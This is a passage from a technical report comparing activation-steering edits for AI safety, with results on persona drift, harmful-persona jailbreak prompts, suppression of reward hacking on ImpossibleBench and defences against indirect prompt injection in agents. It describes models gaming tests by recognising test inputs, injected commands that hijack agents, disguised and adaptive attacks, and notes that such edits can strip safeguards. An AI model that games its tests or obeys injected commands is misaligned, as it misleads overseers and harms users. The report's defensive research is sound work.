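h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Here v is the steering vector, and training also sets w and b. In Llama-3.2-3B, this edit reached a trait score of 91.1 at a coherence of 80, compared with 79.3 for a constant addition trained in the same way.

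### Are fewer layers better?

Editing fewer layers sounds gentler, but Heyman and Vandeputte found the opposite for constant additions. They trained vectors to reproduce prompted hidden states, either at one layer or at all of them, and compared trait scores at the coherence of a prompted model:

| Model | One layer | All layers | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.4 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
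| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

Many small changes may disturb the model less than one large change. But the vectors for all layers were trained together, so training could adjust each one to the others. Difference-in-means vectors are computed separately and might interfere with one another. When applied at all layers, additions of constant strength also seemed easier to overdo than additions whose strength varied from token to token.

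How much an edit harms fluency also depends on the layer. *Steering the Language Axis* found that edits to the last layers of two small models were especially likely to cause repetition. Herbster and colleagues found that strong additions beyond layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, sharply reduced coherence.

### Steering through three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues argue that the residual stream is a poor place to edit because it mixes the persona with everything else the model has computed. They scored attention heads by how much their outputs changed in the direction of the persona. In each model, the same three heads in one layer stood out for all six personas. Switching off high-scoring heads in Qwen sharply reduced the persona but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

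They then compared five places to edit in 12 tests per model, which covered both adding and removing personas. At coherence levels of 80 and above, steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 tests in Qwen and 9 in Llama. When adding humour in Qwen, the average trait score was 60.7 with the heads, 29.6 with the stream just after attention and 17.8 with the stream after the MLP. The exceptions in Llama were harmful personas. When adding hallucination in Llama, the score was 38.5 with the heads and 56.3 with the stream just after attention.

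The heads' advantage may have little to do with the place of the edit. Each head's output oᵢ passes through a fixed matrix Wᵢ before the model adds it to the stream. If the edit adds αvᵢ to each of the three heads, the stream receives

Σ (oᵢ + αvᵢ)Wᵢ = Σ oᵢWᵢ + α Σ vᵢWᵢ

The last term is the same for every token, so in these two models, steering the heads is the same as adding a fixed vector to the stream just after attention. The vector differs because it contains only the part of the persona difference that those three heads wrote. The benefit then comes from a cleaner direction, much like the gain Xenos and colleagues got by filtering out variation shared with other concepts.

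### Do these results apply to the other operations?

Nearly all of these results come from adding a vector. Bas and Novak, Cao and colleagues, and Izawa and colleagues used plain addition, and Heyman and Vandeputte varied only its strength. Eshraghi and colleagues restored the norm after adding and discouraged repetition during generation, so their damage figures may be lower than plain addition would produce.

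Relative-add should show a similar rise and fall at a single layer, because it is addition with a different scale for each token. There is less evidence about rotation. Vu and Nguyen's benchmark scores mostly did not drop across the full circle of rotation angles, but short benchmarks miss much of the damage to long answers. A rotation towards d also stops at d, so its damage curve has an end point, unlike addition's.

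Projecting out has no adjustable strength, so there is no gradual decline to measure. It either works at the chosen layers or disrupts the model immediately, as it did in the RWKV model. Editing fewer tokens is also a doubtful way to limit the damage, because attention heads can still copy information along d from the unedited tokens to the edited ones.

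## Which operation suits which safety purpose?

The choice of operation depends mainly on the states before the edit. If they lack a wanted behaviour, the edit must introduce it, which only addition and rotation can do. If some states show too much of an unwanted behaviour, the edit should remove the excess and leave the other states unchanged. None of the four operations does this in its basic form, so recent safety work often adds a condition for when to apply the edit.

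### Strengthening a wanted behaviour

Projecting out can only remove a component, so strengthening one requires add, relative-add or rotate. At one layer and a modest strength, addition and rotation to the same angle are almost the same edit, so a sensible default is the simplest option, adding d with α set to a fraction of the layer's average norm. Rotation is more attractive when the code edits many layers, because repeated additions keep increasing the state's norm.

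*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this default on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Its direction is the average state when a model answers as its usual self, minus the average state when it fully plays a character such as a hermit or a ghost. The paper added this direction at every token of one middle layer and tested the models on 1,100 prompts that assign a persona likely to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a persona. Steering towards the assistant end cut harmful answers significantly, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. Usually the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when asked in the voice of an eco-extremist how to disrupt polluting businesses, the steered Llama model suggested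 boycotts and reports to regulators.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-32B in nine languages, with 315 harmful requests in each. Adding the assistant direction at a strength of 0.75 lowered the rate of clearly useful harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. They calibrated the strength to each language's average norm. If 0.75 is a fraction of that norm, the edit turns a state at right angles to d by 37°, which is large enough that some of the drop could come from damaged text.

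### Suppressing an unwanted behaviour

Subtracting a fixed vector also pushes down the states that never showed the behaviour. Projecting out sets every component to 0, which may be an unusual value, and it removes negative components too. A threshold edit removes only what lies above a reference level μ:

h' = h − λ·max(0, h·d − μ)d

With μ = 1 and λ = 1, token A has an excess of 2 and moves from (3, 4) to (1, 4). A token at (0.5, 4) is below the threshold and doesn't change. A natural choice for μ is the average component in ordinary text.

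At λ = 1 the edit is a cap, since no component can end up above μ. A smaller λ leaves part of the excess in place. A larger one overshoots, because the new component is μ − (λ − 1) times the excess:

| Component along d before the edit | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 (token A) | 2 | 1 | −61 |
| 30 (token B) | 15.5 | 1 | −898 |

A cap moves a token just above the threshold only slightly, so there is no sudden jump between edited and unedited states. Capping the same direction at several layers also doesn't compound as additions do, because a second cap at the same level does nothing unless a layer in between has added more along d. But μ is a fixed length, so a long state can exceed it while a short one with the same concept score does not.

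A floor, the opposite of a cap, raises any component below a level τ to τ. The threshold method of Herbster and colleagues is a floor when its target equals its threshold.

A developer can also suppress a character trait before deployment. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are difference-in-means directions for such traits, and software extracts them automatically from a plain description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes suppressing a trait either by subtracting its vector while the finished model runs or by adding the vector during fine-tuning (further training on new data) and removing it afterwards.

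Adding a vector for an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose the new data would teach the model to write 3 extra units along a sycophancy direction. If the code already adds those 3 units, training does little to make the weights produce them, and the trait disappears when the code stops adding the vector. The finished model then runs without any edit. The method depends on the vector matching what training would otherwise have taught, since the model could still learn any part of the trait that lies along other directions.

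### Reward hacking: caps against additions

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded, for instance by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Meek, Cox and colleagues compared additions, caps and floors as ways to suppress reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, October 2026). Their main test was ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with corrupted tests that no honest solution can pass.

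They started with 103 recorded runs of up to 120 turns each, 42 of which ended in a successful hack, and built three kinds of direction:

- A difference in means, u, points from sentences in which the model declines to hack towards sentences in which it hacks.
- Gradient descent produced vectors that make honest statements more likely and hacking sentences less likely. Meek and colleagues trained one vector for use with addition and another for use with a cap.
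- A "rules" vector points towards sentences in which the model cites a written set of anti-hacking rules.

The hacking and declining directions that went into u overlap, with a cosine of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of sentence come when the model is about to finish. Subtracting one direction from the other removes the shared part.

The researchers edited layer 35 at every token of the model's reasoning. They ran 30 test tasks twice for each setting, then did the same with the original, solvable versions to measure capability. The table shows selected results in percent. "Neither" covers the remaining runs, including those where the model never submitted an answer.

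| Edit | Hacked | Honest submission | Neither | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 13 | 75 |
| Cap along u at 0 | 10 | 67 | 23 | 75 |
| Cap along u at −8 | 3 | 72 | 25 | 77 |
| Cap along u at −16 | 0 | 85 | 15 | 73 |
| Subtract 4 units of u | 2 | 88 | 10 | 70 |
| Subtract 8 units of u | 0 | 77 | 23 | 70 |
| Trained vector, cap at −8 | 2 | 75 | 23 | 63 |
| Trained vector, add 16 units | 0 | 92 | 8 | 82 |
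| Rules vector, floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 32 | 73 |
| Rules vector, add 16 units | 3 | 83 | 14 | 68 |
| No edit, rules in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 20 | 77 |

Caps and additions both nearly eliminated hacking. But each setting had only 60 runs, so the 90% confidence interval for the unsteered solve rate is 65% to 83%, and nearly every other solve rate in the table falls within it. The results rule out a collapse in capability, but steering may still have lowered the solve rate by a few points.

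Meek and colleagues argue that a cap should be gentler than addition because it makes small changes, affects only some tokens, and puts a firm limit on where the state can go. They also found that the highest component along u in a stretch of reasoning predicted a coming hack better than the average component did, which favours an edit that clips peaks over one that shifts every token.

Capping didn't show the expected advantage. Subtracting u worked about as well, and the best single result came from adding a trained vector. One reason may be that the most effective caps weren't very selective. A cap at −16 lowers every component above −16 to that value, even on tokens unrelated to hacking. If nearly all tokens start above −16, the cap gives them the same component along u and erases differences that subtraction would preserve.

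The floor did worst. It cut hacking from 27% to 10% without increasing honest submissions, so the runs that no longer hacked ended without a valid outcome. Adding nearly 16.5 units of the rules vector to every token worked much better, but that is a much larger edit in total, because a floor at 16.5 adds only 2 units to a token at 14.5 and nothing to one already at 16.5.

Besides discouraging hacking, subtracting u may push the model towards wrapping up and submitting, which would raise the honest-submission rate on impossible tasks. Meek and colleagues built a separate direction for approaching the end of a stretch of reasoning, and its cosine with u was −0.24, so subtracting u moves the activations partly along that direction.

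Putting the rules in the prompt worked about as well as steering and needs no access to the model's internals. Meek and colleagues argue that a prompt is fragile, because most of the benefit disappeared when the user added one sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that stops it passing the tests. But they tested this only on unsteered models, and a steered model might have started hacking again too.

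A test of whether the edits transfer used 309 ordinary-language tasks from a dataset called School of Reward Hacks. The edits first needed new strengths and thresholds, chosen on 91 other examples, because components along the directions were distributed differently in this dataset. The test also used new vectors, trained with honest statements better suited to these tasks.

| Edit | Hacked | Degenerate output |
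|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4% |
| New trained vector, cap at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| New trained vector, cap at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| New trained vector, add 24 units | 12% | 6% |
| New trained vector, add 28 units | 6% | 11% |
| Subtract 24 units of u | 28% | 1% |

Adding 24 units beat the stronger cap on both measures. The two operations used separately trained vectors, so this doesn't compare the operations alone, but the result doesn't support the idea that caps do less harm for the same benefit. The geometric argument for capping is still reasonable, but it needs a test in which the cap and the addition use the same direction and achieve the same reduction.

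### Prompt injection: a threshold that triggers a strong push

Indirect prompt injection hides a command in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. An email might tell the agent to delete a database when the user only asked for a summary. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) used the threshold formula against such attacks, setting μ to the average component on harmless prompts.

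The experiments used two kinds of direction. The role direction is the difference between a command the user has authorised and the same command presented as data. The hijack direction is the difference between runs in which an attack succeeded and runs in which the agent resisted it. The tests come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tool use that includes Slack messaging and office workspace tasks. The edit applied only to the last token before the agent's next action.

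| Model and tasks | Direction | Attack success, no edit | Attack success, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Slack | Random | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Slack | Role | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Slack | Hijack, from Slack runs | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Workspace | Hijack, from Workspace runs | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Slack | Hijack, from Slack runs | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Slack | Hijack, from Slack runs | 82.5% | 34.0% |

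The share of ordinary tasks completed changed by less than 2 points in Qwen and by 2.2 points in Llama. These changes are small, but about a fifth of the attacks on both models still worked.

Editing along the role direction did almost nothing on Slack, even though a probe could tell instructions from data well. In Qwen, the probe ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data 92% of the time. On simpler prompts, though, an edit along the role direction cut attack success from 46% to 26%. So the same formula succeeded or failed depending on the direction, and editing along a direction that a probe reads easily didn't necessarily change the agent's behaviour.

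Yu and colleagues used λ = 32 for these results, which makes the edit very different from a cap. In the earlier example, an excess of 2 becomes a push of 64 in the opposite direction. The threshold determines whether the edit is applied, but the size of the push has little to do with restoring a normal value. On the simpler prompts, attack success was 38% at λ = 4 and λ = 8, 36% at λ = 16 and 26% at λ = 32. The good results are therefore evidence for a strong, targeted push at one token, and provide little evidence about capping. Every directional edit in the main tests uses this formula, so the study doesn't show whether plain subtraction at the same token would have worked as well.

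An edit's effect also depends on which tokens are edited. Across 96 runs on Qwen, 84.4% of attacks succeeded without an edit. Editing the token before the action reduced this to 31.3%, and editing the injected text reduced it to 28.1%. Editing a random token left it at 83.3%.

The edit failed in several ways that matter for a real defence:

- In runs of three or more steps, editing a single token at layer 24 left attack success at 84.1%, compared with 38.6% at layer 20. Over runs of all lengths, editing the whole tool output at layer 24 brought the rate down from 54.2% to 32.3%.
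- Attacks designed to adapt to the defence succeeded 27.4% of the time in Llama with the edit and 26.3% without it.
- Disguised commands got through more often. The edit cut direct attacks from 85.1% to 8.5%, but commands spelled with numbers in place of letters only from 62.1% to 48.5%. A direction built from disguised examples lowered the second figure to 22.4%.
- A direction learned from tool outputs did little against attacks through Slack or through the agent's stored memory. A direction learned from memory attacks cut those from 62.4% to 18.5%.

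A defender would therefore need a separate direction for each source of outside text, and an attacker who knows one of these directions can try to avoid it.

### Testing whether a direction causes a behaviour

Projecting out is the natural first test of whether a behaviour depends on a direction, because it has no strength setting that an experimenter could keep adjusting until the desired result appears. Setting the component along that direction to its usual average instead of 0 avoids one source of false alarms. Adding the direction at several strengths tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

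A more careful test swaps the component with one from another run. If h* is the state from that run, then

h' = h + ((h* − h)·d)d

With h* = (7, 1), token A changes from (3, 4) to (7, 4). The new component is a value the model actually produces, and the rest of the state stays the same.

Yu and colleagues swapped the component along the role direction between paired requests, using 100 pairs in which one request needed a weather tool and the other a calculator. At layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Swapping everything except that component switched it in only 4% to 7%. At layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed the choice.

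This is strong evidence that the "role" direction can control the choice of tool. But the direction probably represents more than whether a command has authority, so its name may be too narrow. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions from the user, so they didn't differ in role, yet the component along this direction accounted for most of the difference between them.

Steering with the reward-hacking direction had a similarly broad effect, extending to honesty outside programming. Meek and colleagues had the model write 120 short stories at each steering strength, in which a character is asked a question and would be worse off for answering honestly. The character lied in 33% of stories without steering, 56% after the strongest addition of u and 27% after the strongest subtraction. In one of the six scenarios, about a padded résumé, lying didn't rise steadily with strength, and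 testing only one story could have given almost any result.

Trying several strengths can also reveal that the kind of behaviour changes with strength. In *The Assistant Axis*, steering slightly away from the assistant end made models more willing to claim a character's identity. A model told to act as a debugger might call itself Alex Carter, a developer with ten years of experience. Steering further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Testing only a strong addition would have suggested that the direction represents mysticism.

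An edit that lowers the target signal may also break something else. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*. They studied implicit toxicity in two models that take images and text. In implicit toxicity, a picture and a caption may each seem harmless but are harmful together. They projected out a difference in means between implicitly toxic and harmless inputs, then ran a classifier on the model's edited internal features.

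| Model | Fall in the implicit-toxicity reading on toxic inputs | Harmless inputs read as harmless, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 87 points | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 points | 83% | 4% |

In LlavaGuard, a safety model, the edit looks ideal. In Qwen, the classifier labelled 96% of harmless inputs as implicitly toxic after the edit. Testing only toxic inputs would have suggested that the edit worked in both models. Zero may be an abnormal value along this direction in Qwen, which the mean correction could fix, or the direction may carry information needed for harmless inputs. Either way, a causal test has to include inputs on which the behaviour should be absent.

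### Running an edit continuously

Most of what a deployed model processes needs no correction, so an edit that acts on every token pays its cost all the time for an occasional benefit. One solution is to check the prompt first. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), researchers use one vector for the condition and another for the behaviour. The code compares the prompt's hidden state with the condition vector c, and if their similarity crosses a threshold, it adds the behaviour vector v during the reply:

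h' = h + αv if the condition holds, and h' = h otherwise

Separate vectors are useful because the best direction for recognising a dangerous request may not be the best one for changing the reply. However, they add more settings to choose, and the researchers warn that the method is highly sensitive to these settings. An imperfect refusal vector can also make refusals inconsistent, even when the condition has fired correctly.

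The threshold is hard to set when dangerous prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check catches it but also fires on 1% of harmless prompts. It then fires about 11 times per 1,000 prompts, and about 10 of those are false alarms. The edit therefore still has to be gentle enough for harmless prompts, even though 99% of them are not edited.

Later methods refine when to edit the state and how strongly. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), which also steers towards constructive alternatives to plain refusal, AdaSteer adjusts the strength using separate directions for harmfulness and rejection, while SafeSwitch uses a trained probe to decide when to act. AlphaSteer learns a correction that depends on the state and is constrained to be near zero for harmless states. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) combines directions for several categories of harm according to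 the estimated risk of each, then rotates the state by an amount that also depends on the risk. Rotation suits edits that vary this much in strength because it leaves the norm unchanged however large the edit is.

A check on the prompt misses problems that begin later. For example, a reward-hacking run starts with an ordinary programming task, and an injected command may arrive only when the agent opens an email. A threshold on the state itself works better in these cases because the code can check it at every token.

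### Activation capping along the assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* proposes such a threshold to stop a model from drifting out of its usual persona. The researchers call it activation capping, but in this report's terms it is a floor, because it raises the component along the assistant direction to τ whenever that component is below τ. With τ = 5, token A would move from (3, 4) to (5, 4), while token B would stay at (30, 40).

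In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the conversation was about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Drift was also associated with answering harmful questions. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, the component along the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model then answered a harmful question.

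The researchers calculated the components for 912,000 sample responses and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as τ. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving capability. They had to apply the floor at several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect, and the best ranges covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

This edit may not be very selective. The 25th percentile is roughly where the average ordinary assistant response lies, so if ordinary states are spread evenly around that average, the floor raises about half of them, though mostly by small amounts. It could also narrow the model's range as a writer. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end, and the floor limits that movement whether or not the new persona is dangerous. The roles of angel and demon lay about equally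 far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The threshold doesn't carry over to other languages either. Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen's unprompted persona in 31 languages. Only the English persona was above the threshold, which had been set on English text, and the languages with the least text on the web tended to be furthest below it. An edit meant to act only occasionally in English would therefore act on the unprompted persona in each of the other 30 languages, most strongly in languages such as Swahili.

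The direction of the assistant axis also varies by language. The cosine between a language's own axis and the English one ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, while two separate measurements of the English axis had a cosine of 0.97. Noise explains only part of the gap for Swahili, since two measurements of the Swahili axis had a cosine of 0.89. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how much an English floor would damage answers in other languages, but a developer who calibrated the floor only on English would have no warning of any such damage.

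### A projection at run time

Park and colleagues tested a continuous edit in LlavaGuard as well. While the model wrote its answers, they removed a share α of its component along several selected directions at layer 24:

h' = h − α[(h·d₁)d₁ + (h·d₂)d₂ + …]

The evaluation used 200 pairs of a safe image and a safe text that together lead to unsafe output, and another 200 pairs that should lead to safe output. Two judge models rated the answers.

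| α | Unsafe answers, first judge (GPT-5.2) | Unsafe answers, second judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Failures on safe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 91.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 83.5% | 0% |

Full removal prevented 7 unsafe answers out of 200 according to one judge and 15 according to the other. The edit did no visible harm to safe pairs, but the model still answered unsafely on most of the others. The effect had looked far larger inside the model, where deleting 5% of the selected features lowered the classifier's reading of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to 0%. Park and colleagues note that the run-time edit is weaker than that deletion and that the model may compensate for a change at one layer as it generates its answer.

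If the directions overlap, the formula removes their shared part more than once. For token C and the two overlapping directions used earlier, it gives (−3, 0, 12) at α = 1, instead of the (0, 0, 12) it gives for perpendicular directions.

Projection doesn't noticeably slow generation. Over 50 samples, generation took 3.09 seconds per sample with the projection and 3.13 without it, a difference well within normal variation. Most of the work is in finding the directions, and in finding them again whenever a new version of the model makes them out of date.

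### Choosing an operation

Anyone who can change a model's hidden states can also use these edits to weaken its safeguards, by reversing a protective edit or removing a protective direction.

In the table, a dagger (†) marks choices that rest on geometry alone.

| Purpose | First choice | Reason | Main risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a behaviour at one layer | Add, scaled to the layer's average norm | Reaches states that lack the behaviour | Affects every token, and text degrades at high strengths | Moderate: several models and languages, but few comparisons with rotation |
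| Strengthen a behaviour when token norms vary widely † | Relative-add, leaving out the first token | Turns long and short states equally | Still ignores how much of the behaviour is present | None beyond geometry |
| Strengthen a behaviour at many layers | Rotate in the state's own plane | Length doesn't compound | A large turn shrinks the rest of the state | Weak: one favourable comparison, with the opposite result for strong edits at one layer |
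| Suppress a behaviour that appears in bursts | Cap, with λ = 1 | Removes only the excess | A low threshold affects nearly every token | Weak: effective in one model, but subtraction did about as well |
| Stop fine-tuning from teaching a trait † | Add the trait's vector during training only | Leaves the weights less to learn, and the finished model runs unedited | The model may learn the trait along other directions | Not weighed here beyond the geometric argument |
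| Test whether a model needs a direction | Project out, with the mean correction | No strength to tune | Can also damage inputs without the behaviour | Moderate: many studies, but controls vary |
| Test whether a direction can change a behaviour | Swap the component with one from another run | Uses values the model really produces | The direction may represent more than its name suggests | Moderate: large effects, mainly in one model family |
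| Deployment, with a risk visible in the prompt † | Add only when a condition on the prompt holds | Leaves most prompts alone | False alarms, and problems that begin later | Not weighed here beyond the geometric argument |
| Deployment, with a risk that appears during a task | Threshold on the state, checked at the tokens that matter | Can respond to new text | Adaptive attacks, new sources of text and other languages | Moderate for short tasks, weak for long ones and determined attackers |
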